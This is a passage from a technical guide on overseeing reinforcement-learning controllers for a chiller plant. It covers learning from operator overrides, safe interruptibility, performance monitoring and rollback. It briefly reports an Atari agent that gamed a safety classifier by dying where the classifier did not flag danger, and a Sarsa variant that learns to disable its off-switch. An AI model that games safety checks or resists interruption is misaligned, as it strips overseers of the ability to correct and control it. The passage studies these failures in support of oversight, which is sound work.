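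Imitation uses the operator's action as the correct answer. In HG-DAgger, a person takes control when the learner enters a dangerous situation and keeps it until the danger has passed. The learner then trains on the person's actions from those periods, together with earlier demonstrations. For a single setpoint, the objective could be

$$\min_\pi \sum_{t\in D} \big(\pi(o_t)-a_t^{H}\big)^2$$

where $D$ contains the demonstrations and overrides, $a_t^H$ is the person's action and $o_t$ is what the learner can observe. If $D$ contains 48 decisions at 7.5 °C from similar afternoons and the 16 at 6.0 °C, the best single answer is about 7.1 °C. The policy would then waste almost 4 kW on quiet afternoons and still be too warm for an event.

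Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. In 5,000 samples of driving, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. A policy trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. A policy trained with DAgger, an older method that switches control at random between person and learner, had one collision and left the road once. Kelly and colleagues caution that the small amount of driving limits the statistical significance of these results.

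A third approach penalises the action that came before the override. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases}-1 & \text{if a person takes over at step } t+1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and train the policy to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards. This doesn't require the person's own action to be good. In the example, the penalty falls on the 12:45 decision to hold 7.5 °C, which was a sensible choice given what the controller could measure.

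In a simulated task where a robot hand turns a pen, a policy that scored only 10% of an expert's score stood in for the human operator. RLIF reached 64% and HG-DAgger 29%. A separate model of good play chose most of the takeover times, so the timing was informative even though the corrections were poor. When takeovers were random, RLIF reached only 28%. With a human operator and a real robot arm, RLIF learned to insert a peg with 100% success in 20 minutes and to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

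RLIF needs no reward besides the override penalty, which would be a serious fault in a chiller plant. Operators rarely override a low chilled-water setpoint, so a policy that only avoids overrides could settle at 5.0 °C and use 10 kW more than the existing controller. Engineers would have to add the override penalty to the energy reward and choose the penalty's weight. If the penalty were 100 kWh per override and a 7.5 °C setpoint led to an override on one afternoon in ten, the expected penalty would be 10 kWh per afternoon. Running at 7.5 instead of 7.0 °C for four hours saves 20 kWh, so the policy would still choose 7.5 °C.

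Dead time makes it harder to identify which decisions led to an override. When an operator reacts to a warm room, the controller's last few decisions cannot have caused the warmth because they have not yet taken effect. A critic can pass the penalty back to earlier decisions if its inputs include the recent setpoints, but this takes more data. *Res-HIL* (2026), a robotics method, spreads the penalty over several steps and makes it largest just before the takeover. With its illustrative setting of three steps, every penalised decision in the example plant would come from the last 45 minutes, too late to have affected the room.

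### Learning to block actions

The fourth use is to train a classifier that predicts which actions a person would block. Saunders and colleagues called theirs the Blocker. It minimises

$$-\sum_t \big[b_t\log p(s_t,a_t) + (1-b_t)\log(1-p(s_t,a_t))\big]$$

where $b_t$ is 1 if the person blocked the action and 0 if not, and $p$ is the predicted probability of a block. The Blocker then stops any action for which $p$ exceeds a threshold.

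Before 13:00 on the Tuesday of the override, the controller had made 20 requests for 7.5 °C in nearly identical conditions, and the operator had allowed them all. If the override counts as one blocked request, the classifier should predict a 1 in 21 chance of an override, or about 5%. A threshold below 5% would rule out 7.5 °C on every mild day, and a higher one would miss the next override. If the controller keeps requesting 7.5 °C until 17:00 and all 16 displaced requests count as blocked, the predicted probability rises to 44%, although the operator made only one judgement.

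Saunders and colleagues ran the experiments on three Atari games and defined certain outcomes in each as catastrophes. A person watched every frame for about four and a half hours before the Blocker took over. In Pong and Space Invaders, no catastrophes occurred. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in more varied ways, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier Road Runner Blocker failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a way to earn points by dying in a part of the screen that the classifier did not flag as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Carelessly recorded operator overrides could cause similar failures on a plant.

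The games also showed why a penalty cannot replace a block. A Pong agent that had learned to avoid the catastrophe still attempted it about once in 80 games. The attempts became rarer or stopped only when Saunders and colleagues switched learning off, which they took as evidence that the agent had been forgetting what it had learned. A plant should therefore keep any necessary block in place while the policy is learning. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not trained with, so a new policy version might not need a new Blocker.

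Collecting enough examples is a bigger obstacle. The time a person spends watching is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ the number of observations for each catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophes needed for training. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 came to just over four hours. For an agent that already avoided most catastrophes, $\rho$ would be about 100,000 and the same training set would take 110 days. If the example plant had one override a week, it would need 2.3 years to collect 120.

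*UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further in robotics by training an agent that decides when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control. The agent learns alongside the policy, and a person can still step in if needed. On a plant, such an agent would be a second changing component that engineers would have to test and approve.

### How people actually intervene

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) had eight people supervise simulated robots through 24 training runs. People intervened when progress had stalled or reversed over several steps, and their corrections were often poor. The robot's actions were about as good just before a takeover as at other times, which casts doubt on the assumption that people take over when a robot chooses a bad action.

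Four people then tested six learning methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn within the allotted time, and HG-DAgger learned something but copied the imperfect corrections too closely. The best results came from a new method, Q-OIL, which adds a bonus $b$ to the reward for the person's action:

$$y_{\text{opt}} = r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

The critic $Q_{\text{task}}$ trains without the bonus. This separation is necessary because a single critic would credit the bonus to the earlier actions that led to the override. In the example plant, it would reward the 12:45 choice of 7.5 °C for prompting the operator to step in.

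One person trained Q-OIL on three tasks on a real robot arm. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than with other methods and almost 30% less human effort. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) takes a related approach, relying more on imitation where people correct the robot reliably and more on the critic elsewhere.

Even the same person may not intervene at the same moment twice. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures, five times each, and asked when they would take over. More than half of the choices differed by over a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, which is a long time for a fast robot.

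GAINS therefore trains a critic to predict a range of possible returns instead of an average, and chooses actions whose worst outcomes are least bad. On a simulated box-arranging task, it succeeded 94% of the time, well above RLIF's rate. In these simulations, people chose when to intervene, but a trained policy supplied the corrections.

### Why plant overrides are hard to interpret

Operators base some overrides on facts that the controller cannot measure. RLCore's chief executive gives the example of an American football game, when an operator knows that the load on a water system will rise but the learning agent lacks that information. WaterWorld also reports that RLCore's agent does not learn directly from operators' manual actions, only indirectly through the historical plant data used in its warm-up phase.

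Keeping such overrides as ordinary data can mislead a critic, just as missing weather data can. If operators always switch to colder water before a crowd arrives, the critic attributes the crowd's extra power use to the colder water. Giving the controller the missing information, such as the number of people booked into each room or a calendar of matches, reliably fixes this.

Differences between shifts create another bias. If the day shift intervenes at 23.3 °C and the night shift at 23.8 °C, a policy that avoids overrides can learn to run warmer at night, even though the building responds to warm water the same way day and night. Operators may also intervene more often in the weeks after an update because they distrust a version they don't yet know, and penalizing those overrides would discourage whatever the update changed.

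The absence of an override is even less informative. A policy that holds 5.0 °C wastes energy without making anyone uncomfortable, so operators have little reason to step in. If they look at only four of the day's 96 decisions, nobody has judged the other 92, yet RLIF would give those a reward of 0 and the Blocker would treat them as safe.

### Which learning rules ignore interruptions

Overrides can affect learning even when engineers never intended to train on them. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. If people shut it down because of rain half the times it goes out, its average reward outside falls to 0.5. The robot then learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

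They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it approaches the behaviour that would be best if no one ever interrupted it again. An interruption temporarily replaces the learner's policy $\pi$ with another, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$:

$$\pi_{\text{applied}}(a|s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a|s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a|s)$$

Here $I(s)$ is the probability that state $s$ calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ prevents some interruptions so that the learner can still explore.

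Whether interruptions bias the learner depends on its training target.

| Algorithm | Training target | Safely interruptible? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ | Yes |
| Sarsa | $r+\gamma Q(s',a_{t+1})$, with the action actually taken next | No |
| Safe-Sarsa | $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ drawn from the learner's own policy | Yes |

Suppose that four hours at 7.5 °C almost always lead to a four-hour override at 6.0 °C, but operators never override 7.0 °C. With the override hours included, 7.5 °C saves about 7.5 kW on average, while 7.0 °C saves 10 kW. Sarsa would therefore learn to choose 7.0 °C, whereas Q-learning would still choose 7.5 °C because it saves 15 kW when nobody intervenes.

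The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The learner must also try every action in every state infinitely often while its own exploration fades. The factor $\theta_t$ may approach 1, but only slowly enough to allow this. A chiller plant with continuous temperatures and a neural network critic does not meet these conditions. The result also concerns the long-run limit rather than the first year. If operators always block 7.5 °C in hot weather, even Q-learning gets no data about 7.5 °C in those conditions. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy can be made safely interruptible.

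The distinction is still useful for choosing a training target. BCOOLER's model learned from the plant's average power over a fixed period after each action. With a one-hour period, the target for the example's 12:45 decision would average 15 minutes at 7.5 °C with 45 minutes at 6.0 °C, making 7.5 °C look about 11 kW worse than it is. Engineers should exclude such decisions as well as the override itself, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted periods can also introduce a bias.

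*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to other ways of changing an agent's actions. It finds that some algorithms ignore the changes, while others learn to avoid changes that lower their reward. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a version of Sarsa that learns from the modified action tries to disable its off-switch. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers several agents that learn together, as separate controllers for chillers and pumps might.

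Safe interruptibility is desirable only if the reward is right, and Orseau and Armstrong assume it is. If operators override 7.5 °C because the building gets too humid, and humidity is missing from both the reward and the constraints, Q-learning will keep requesting 7.5 °C, while RLIF would learn to avoid it. Engineers therefore need to know why an operator intervened before they decide whether the policy should learn from the override.

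### What to log

A useful record takes the operator only a few seconds, because software can fill in everything except the reason and the planned end.

| Field | Entry for the example override |
|---|---|
| Reason | expected crowd: 200 visitors from 14:00 |
| Time | 13:00 on Tuesday, day shift |
| Displaced action | 7.5 °C, and each later request until control returned |
| Applied action | 6.0 °C |
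| Duration | four hours, with a planned end at 17:00 |
| Plant state | hottest room at 23.25 °C, last four setpoints all 7.5 °C |
| Controller | policy version and ensemble disagreement |

The list of reasons should include "I don't trust this action" and "not sure", or operators will pick a false reason. Engineers can then respond to each kind of override differently, adding an input if the controller lacked a fact, or a temporary bound if there was an equipment problem. If the available measurements already showed that the action was bad, engineers can penalise it in training and add the situation to the approval tests. They should keep overrides made out of distrust out of the training data until someone has investigated them.

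Ensemble disagreement is worth recording because it can show when the policy is in a situation it can't handle well. Kelly and colleagues logged it at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the entries to set a threshold. In simulation, cars that started above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it. In the example plant, disagreement would probably be low before the visitors arrived, since none of the ensemble's networks had information about them.

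Engineers can learn about decisions that operators left alone by asking them to judge ten of these decisions each week, chosen at random, with some repeated to measure consistency. At one minute each, this would take less than nine hours a year and give 520 judgements, ten times as many as operators would provide by overriding one decision a week. The sample would include cold, wasteful setpoints that no one had a reason to override.

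## Detecting that an update has made performance worse

An update can pass every test, run for weeks without an override and still make the plant perform worse. Catching this requires both fast and slow monitoring. A room close to its temperature limit requires action within minutes, but a 15 kW rise in power takes days to confirm because it is no larger than ordinary daily variation.

### Triggers that act at once

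| Trigger | In the example plant | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint margin | the hottest room is heading above 23.75 °C | existing controller takes over |
| Oscillation | the setpoint changes direction more than eight times in six hours | existing controller takes over |
| Sensor fault | a reading is missing, impossible, or frozen after a 1 °C setpoint change | existing controller takes over and learning stops |
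| Overrides | four in a week, when one is usual | an engineer reviews the version that day |
| Energy use | a running total of excess power crosses a threshold | engineers compare the version with its predecessor |

The margin trigger has to include the warming that recent setpoint increases will still cause. If the hottest room reads 23.4 °C and the water setpoint has risen by 0.75 °C in the past hour, the room is heading for almost 23.8 °C, so the existing controller should take over immediately.

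This trigger should not wait for statistical significance. Suppose an update raises the chance of a warm afternoon from one day in 100 to one in ten. The first warm afternoon is significant at the 5% level only if it comes within five days, but it comes on the tenth day on average. A second would be enough evidence, but that takes 20 days on average. A needless day at 6.0 °C instead of 7.0 °C wastes only $24. If a warm afternoon costs the owner $1,000, handing over is worthwhile whenever the chance of one exceeds 2.4%.

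Thresholds can also be too tight. Luo and colleagues found that some of their limits on measurements were so strict that both the rule-based controller and BCOOLER broke them. Engineers can avoid this by testing each threshold on the existing controller's records before relying on it.

Oscillation may come from a sticking valve in a lower loop rather than from the policy. Holding the setpoint fixed for an hour or two helps to identify the source, since an oscillation that continues during that time does not come from the policy. A sensor fault is not evidence for or against the update, so operators can redeploy the same version once the sensor is fixed.

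Override counts are weaker evidence. If operators override the controller once a week on average, four or more overrides would occur by chance in about 2% of weeks, and operators may override a new version more often because they distrust it. Four overrides in a week therefore justify a review, but not an automatic conclusion that the update made performance worse.

### Building a fair comparison

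Energy use is harder to judge because weather and occupancy affect it more than most updates do. To help account for both, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between BCOOLER and the rule-based controller. Load follows daily and weekly cycles. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week within a fortnight.

They then grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers only within each group, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to more common conditions. The invented figures below show why this is necessary.

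| | Version 11 | Version 12 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool hours | 440 kW (40% of its hours) | 450 kW (60% of its hours) | +10 kW |
| Hot hours | 560 kW (60%) | 570 kW (40%) | +10 kW |
| All hours | 512 kW | 498 kW | −14 kW |

Version 12 uses 10 kW more in both kinds of weather, but its overall average is 14 kW lower because it ran during more cool hours.

Sorting hours by load can mislead if the controller changes the load. Warmer water removes less heat from the rooms for a while, which lowers the measured load and moves those hours into a different bucket. Sorting by outdoor temperature and occupancy is safer because the controller cannot affect them.

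Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover, but a heavy building can store heat for longer, so this may not be enough. If a new version lets the example building warm up and the old version needs 300 kWh to cool it again, half of that energy might be used after the discarded period. This would add almost 7 kW to the old version's average for the rest of the day and make the new version look better than it is. Strict alternation cannot reveal this error, because every day under the old version follows a day under the new one. Randomizing the order, or running each version for two or three days at a time, gives some days that follow a day under the same version.

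Alternating daily between the old and updated controllers protects well against seasonal drift. If cooler weather lowers power by 0.5 kW a day, comparing the fortnight before an update with the fortnight after it gives a false saving of 7 kW. With alternate days, the error is at most 0.5 kW.

Running an older controller for part of a trial costs money if the new version is better. Suppose that version 12 saves 15 kW compared with the existing controller and version 11 saves 10 kW. In a four-week trial, running version 11 for 14 days gives up $168 of savings, while running the existing controller for 14 days gives up $504. Comparing version 12 with version 11 is also more useful, because version 12 could be worse than version 11 and still beat the existing controller. If version 12 turns out to be bad, alternating it with an older controller halves the damage during the trial.

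### Adding up small daily excesses

After the trial, the new version runs every day, with no comparison alongside it. Engineers can still compare its weather-adjusted daily power with the level expected from the trial. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up excesses too small to stand out on any one day.

Its formula follows from asking how much more likely each reading is if the plant has got worse. Let $z_t$ be the day's power minus its expected value, divided by the standard deviation of 15 kW. Without a change, $z_t$ averages zero. After a worsening of $\delta$ standard deviations, it averages $\delta$. For normally distributed readings, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for one day is

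$$\delta z_t - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \delta\left(z_t - \frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

Adding these terms from the day the worsening began gives the total evidence for it. Nobody knows that day, so the chart uses whichever starting day gives the most evidence. In practice, this means resetting the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. Dropping the constant factor $\delta$ leaves

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad k = \frac{\delta}{2}$$

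and the chart raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. As Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains, setting it to half the target shift gives the fastest detection of that shift among charts with the same false-alarm rate.

Suppose the example plant should use 490 kW at 7.0 °C, and an update raises its power use to 505 kW. This 15 kW increase is one standard deviation, so the allowance is 0.5. The threshold is 5.

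| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (kW) | 511 | 493 | 520 | 502 | 484 | 517 | 508 | 499 | 514 | 505 |
| $S_t$ | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

The alarm comes on day ten, a typical delay, although no single reading was more than two standard deviations above normal. The statistics company SAS publishes tables of average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. The last column here gives SAS's figures for these settings, converted into energy.

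| Worsening | Average days to alarm | Extra energy used by then |
|---|---|---|
| none | 931 (a false alarm) | – |
| 3.75 kW | 142 | 12,750 kWh |
| 7.5 kW | 38 | 6,840 kWh |
| 15 kW | 10.4 | 3,740 kWh |
| 30 kW | 4.0 | 2,890 kWh |

The smallest drop in performance wastes the most energy before the chart detects it, and all of that energy counts against the performance budget. A two-sided chart, which also reports improvements, gives a false alarm every 465 days.

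The values in the tables are for a sum that starts at zero. Performance is most likely to get worse when a new version takes over, so engineers can start the sum at 2.5 at that point. This shortens the average delay in detecting a 15 kW worsening to about six days, while false alarms remain about 900 days apart.

The expected power has to be accurate too. After a 52-day warm-up, its standard error is about 2 kW. If the estimate is too low by that amount, the chart raises a false alarm about every 310 days instead of every 931.

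### When one day resembles the next

Published run lengths also assume independent readings. Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) write in *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* that readings become correlated when they arrive faster than the effect of a disturbance fades. In a building, a humid spell or a school holiday can affect readings for several days in a row.

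If every such error lasts exactly two days, each one enters the sum twice. The chart then behaves as if it had one reading per two-day spell and a threshold of only 2.5, so it raises a false alarm after about 69 spells, or 137 days.

Charting the 15-minute readings does not help. An error that lasts all day enters the sum 96 times, so if the settings stay the same, a day only 8.3 kW above normal is enough for an alarm. That happens on 29% of ordinary days. *The effect of serial correlation on the in-control average run length* (1996) similarly derives that false alarms from a variant of CUSUM become more frequent as positive correlation increases.

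One remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and chart the prediction errors. Its weakness, as Larsen and colleagues point out, is that the prediction adapts to the worsening. If 60% of each day's deviation carries over to the next, a 15 kW worsening produces an average error of 15 kW on the first day and 6 kW after that. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of 12 kW, so the lasting shift is half a standard deviation, and detection takes about 38 days on average instead of ten. Retuning the chart for this smaller shift, with an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 8, cuts the delay to about 29 days, with a false alarm every 737 days.

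The other remedy is to keep the original readings and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. Engineers can find that threshold by simulating readings that are correlated in the same way as their plant's.

### Looking at the results every day

A significance test is valid if engineers choose the number of days in advance and test once. In practice, they look at the energy figures every morning and act as soon as something seems wrong. If they run a two-sided test at the 5% level after each of the first 50 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32%.

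In a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tested an ordinary statistical bound set to fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they checked it only once, but its failure rate quickly rose above 10% when they checked it repeatedly as data arrived. The failure rate of a bound designed for repeated checking stayed within the limit.

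That bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of daily ranges with, say, a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. These ranges are wider than ordinary ones. After 14 days, an ordinary 95% range for the example plant's average power extends 7.9 kW either side of the estimate, while the range from a confidence sequence tuned for that period extends about 12 kW.

An e-process does the same job for a test. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets each day that the plant has got worse, at odds that are fair if it has not. For the example plant, the gambler's wealth is

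$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} e^{\,\delta z_i - \delta^2/2}$$

If performance has not changed, the expected wealth is $1 no matter when someone stops the test. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20. With $\delta = 1$ and the ten readings above, the wealth is $16 on day six and $33 on day seven. Engineers could check the wealth every morning and stop the update once it reaches $20, which here happens on day seven. This rule has at most a 5% chance of ever stopping a harmless update.

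The calculation is closely related to CUSUM. The CUSUM in the table never returned to zero, so it equals the logarithm of the gambler's wealth, and its threshold of 5 corresponds to $148. The two methods differ when an update runs well at first. Each ordinary day cuts the gambler's wealth by about 40% on a typical path, so after three good months almost none would be left, and a later fault would take much longer to detect. CUSUM resets to zero, which avoids this delay, but it eventually raises a false alarm. It therefore makes sense to use an e-process to judge a new version over its first weeks and CUSUM to monitor it from then on.

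*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen alternative can leave the test powerless even when performance has changed. For example, if performance has worsened by 6 kW but the gambler bets on 15 kW, the wealth still shrinks by about 10% a day. Spreading the initial dollar over several bets, such as 5, 10 and 15 kW, avoids relying on a single guess.

### Monitoring harm instead of change

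Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a monitor that raises an alarm only when performance has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. A monitor that looks for any change in the data will raise an alarm every autumn. Their method computes an upper bound on the model's original error rate and a lower bound on its current one, and raises the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. On the example plant, the tolerance could be 5 kW, so that nobody has to investigate smaller losses.

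In one test, a neural network trained on clean handwritten digits was given distorted ones. Shifting the digits within the image looks harmless to a person, but it was the only distortion tested that consistently reduced the network's accuracy. How different the data look is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy will suffer. The detection method allows the data to keep drifting, but it assumes that examples are independent, which isn't true for a controller because its actions influence the data it sees next.

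Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, monitored a program that continuously corrected forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. The monitor's 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the data are exchangeable, meaning that the order of the readings carries no information. On artificial exchangeable data, the monitor fired in at most one of 60 runs. On real data, it fired in all 135 runs, although the 5% limit would allow only about seven. It also fired in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift when the correction program was running, so the program's own adaptation was enough to break the assumption.

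The dependence arose partly because consecutive readings shared 95 of their 96 values. A controller that decides every 15 minutes and records average power over the following hour has the same problem, because consecutive averages share 45 minutes of data.

The alarms then caused damage. Each one made the program adapt faster and partly reset its estimates. During one disturbance in the weather data, this raised the peak error to 12 times that of an unmonitored version, and with two other forecasting models the program diverged. The useful component was a simple rule that limited the influence of isolated outliers and carried no statistical guarantee. The study covers one configuration and no physical plant, but its advice to count the alarms on ordinary data before trusting a monitor applies here too. A plant's response to an alarm should also do little harm if the alarm is false, which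 favours returning to a known earlier version of the controller over speeding up its learning.

Work on learned controllers avoids part of this problem by separating monitoring from learning. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a method for monitoring a learned function meant to certify that the system will stay safe. The policy and the certificate stay fixed during each episode, and any retraining happens between episodes. The false-alarm limit applies to each episode separately, so with a 5% limit, a plant that treated each day as an episode could have about 18 false alarms a year.

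### Finding out whether the update was to blame

An alarm shows that performance has changed, but the update may not be the cause. Equipment, sensors and command software may also have changed, as in the BCOOLER tests.

Suppose version 12 of the controller takes over in the week when a technician services the chiller, and power rises from 490 to 505 kW. The most direct test is to run version 11 again on alternate days. If the plant now uses 505 kW under version 11 as well, the servicing or some other change in the plant caused the rise. If it still uses 490 kW under version 11, the update caused it. Each version must run for eight days before a 15 kW difference reaches twice its standard error.

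An update and a change in the plant can also worsen performance together. Fouling might leave the chiller unable to cool the building on hot days with the warmer water that version 12 uses, even though version 12 was better when the chiller was clean. Engineers then need to clean the chiller before they can judge the policy.

An easier way to investigate the cause is to estimate when performance began to worsen, using the last day on which the CUSUM was zero. Larsen and colleagues developed a chart that identified the correct date more often than CUSUM did in simulations. An estimated start three weeks before the update would point to another cause, but no chart can separate two events in the same week. Postponing updates around maintenance and sensor calibration is easier than trying to separate their effects afterwards.

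The Harris benchmark, which control engineers have used since 1989 to assess control loops, can show whether a temperature varies more because of its controller or because of larger disturbances. No controller can correct a disturbance before the dead time has passed, so some variation is unavoidable. The benchmark compares this minimum with the variation that actually occurs:

$$\eta = \frac{\big(1+\psi_1^2+\dots+\psi_{d-1}^2\big)\,\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_y^2}$$

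Here $d$ is the dead time in samples, $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the new disturbance arriving at each sample, $\psi_i$ is the share of that disturbance remaining after $i$ samples, and $\sigma_y^2$ is the measured variance. Engineers can estimate all of these except $d$ from ordinary operating records.

In the example plant, $d = 4$. Suppose that new disturbances to the hottest room have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C and fade by 10% every 15 minutes. The smallest achievable standard deviation of the room's temperature is then 0.17 °C. If the measured standard deviation is 0.25 °C, the index is 0.48. Suppose it rises to 0.35 °C after an update. If the disturbances have not changed, the index falls to 0.24 and the controller is the likely cause. If the building has become busier and the disturbances are 40% larger, the index stays at 0.48.

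A high index does not mean a policy is good. A controller that holds the water at a steady 5.0 °C would score well while wasting energy, and a policy that saves energy by letting rooms warm and cool would score badly. Reaching an index of 1 can also require larger moves than the move limit allows. The benchmark is therefore most useful for the regulatory loops below the policy, where a falling index may reveal a sticking valve whose effects an engineer would otherwise blame on the update.

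### When versions change too often to judge

If the controller is updated nightly, about ten versions have contributed to the excess by the time CUSUM raises an alarm for a 15 kW worsening. The alarm is therefore evidence of a problem with the learning process rather than with last night's version.

| Worsening to detect | Days needed for each of two versions | Updates that engineers can judge in a year |
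|---|---|---|
| 15 kW | 8 | about 23 |
| 10 kW | 18 | about 10 |
| 5 kW | 72 | 2 or 3 |

An owner who wants to know whether each update helped must therefore update less often. Otherwise, the owner can accept nightly updates within approved limits and judge them as a group, by comparing them with a frozen reference version that runs one day a week.

The reference for measuring performance has to stay fixed, like the one that limits policy changes. If each nightly update adds 0.2 kW to the plant's power use, comparing consecutive versions won't show the increase, but after three months the plant will use 18 kW more. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes measuring degradation against the average return over all the versions so far. It also addresses how close the version engineers finally select comes to the best one produced in training.

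Choosing the best version from daily readings is unreliable. If 30 nightly versions are equally good, the one with the lowest reading will look about 31 kW better than it is. Engineers who compare later versions with that reading would see a decline that never happened, so they need to run the chosen version again on new days before using it as a reference.

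## Rolling back an update and restarting learning

An engineer can stop a bad version from controlling the plant within one 15-minute decision interval, but must then choose its replacement. Suppose a warm room sets off an alarm while version 13 of the example plant's policy is running at 8.0 °C. Version 12 ran at 7.5 °C but failed a hot-weather test, so it is approved only for outdoor temperatures up to 32 °C. Version 11 ran at 7.0 °C and passed every test. The existing controller holds 6.0 °C.

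### Which controller should take over

| Destination | Suitable when | Unsuitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version (12) | the trouble began with the latest update, and version 12 has run well in similar weather | earlier updates may share the fault |
| Last version approved for all conditions (11) | the fault may be several updates old, or the weather is about to change | the plant has changed since the approval |
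| Existing controller (6.0 °C) | a limit is in danger, the cause is unknown or the plant has changed | its own rules are out of date |

If a controller is updated nightly, rolling back to the previous version is rarely a good choice, because when an alarm sounds, that version probably already has most of the same fault.

If the plant has changed, older policies may be unsuitable too. Suppose a half-closed valve makes the hottest room 1.0 °C warmer at every setpoint. The room reaches 24.5 °C under version 13, 24.25 °C under version 12 and 24.0 °C, exactly the limit, under version 11. Only the existing controller keeps it below the limit, at 23.5 °C. If the valve added 2.0 °C, the room would exceed the limit under that controller too, and even water at 5.0 °C would only just keep it within the limit. Running the existing controller one day a week, which engineers need for energy comparisons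 anyway, also shows whether the fallback still works.

Early losses in fine-tuning often reverse, but waiting for a poor update to recover could take months on a live plant. In the simulated tasks of *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all 24 runs regained their earlier performance. The median run took 12,000 steps and the slowest took up to 38,000, which would be 125 days and 13 months on the example plant. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) adds another reason to keep a frozen copy, because none of the algorithms it tested fully prevented severe losses when the initial policy had learned from high-quality data, and better initial policies tended to lose more.

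### What to restore with the weights

| Part of a version | What happens if it comes from a different version |
|---|---|
| Weights | the plant runs a different policy |
| Input scaling | every measurement enters the network at the wrong value |
| Constraint settings | the policy runs under limits that nobody tested it with |
| Optimiser state | the first training steps continue in the failed version's direction |
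| Replay buffer's version | training may reproduce the failed update |

A scaling mismatch is easy to miss because the software reports no error. Suppose a policy computes its setpoint as $6.6 - 0.4x$, where $x$ is the outdoor temperature minus 20, divided by 10. At 35 °C outdoors, the setpoint is 6.0 °C. A later version, trained mostly on winter data, subtracts 10 instead of 20. Restoring the old weights but keeping the new scaling lowers the setpoint to 5.6 °C. The water is then 0.4 °C too cold in all weather, which wastes 4 kW.

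Standard software does not necessarily save all five parts together, and training cannot resume from a saved policy alone, although the policy is enough to run the plant. Stable-Baselines3 is an open-source library of reinforcement learning algorithms. Its documentation page *On saving and loading* lists the policy's weights, the optimiser state and the library version among the contents of a saved model. The library leaves out the replay buffer by default. Its *Examples* page recommends saving and reloading the buffer so that later training is stable, and tells users to save the input-scaling statistics as well.

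A few constraint settings belong to the plant rather than to the controller version, so a rollback must not change them. If engineers have lowered the room limit from 24.0 to 23.5 °C for a new tenant, restoring version 11 must not bring back the old limit. The rollback should still restore that version's move limits and uncertainty multiplier.

Engineers should store the weights instead of planning to recreate them from logged data. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) tested recreating a language model's weights by replaying the original updates in order on the archived data. With the original update rule, small numerical differences grew by several orders of magnitude and performance collapsed. A replay with a different training objective followed the original run much more closely. Storing the weights takes little space. Based on their published layer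 sizes, BCOOLER's ten networks had roughly 8 million weights, or about 33 megabytes, so a year of nightly versions would fit in about 12 gigabytes.

Engineers can keep newer data when they restore the old replay buffer. *Learning to Fold* (2026), an account of a prizewinning entry in a robotics contest, describes going back to a checkpoint a few days old and training it on everything collected since, including data from the newer versions. It reports that this freed the policy from poor solutions where continuous training had got stuck. The account includes only four such rollbacks and no controlled comparison. On a plant, engineers should first restore the older version's buffer, then check the newer data before adding them.

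### Taking over without a jolt

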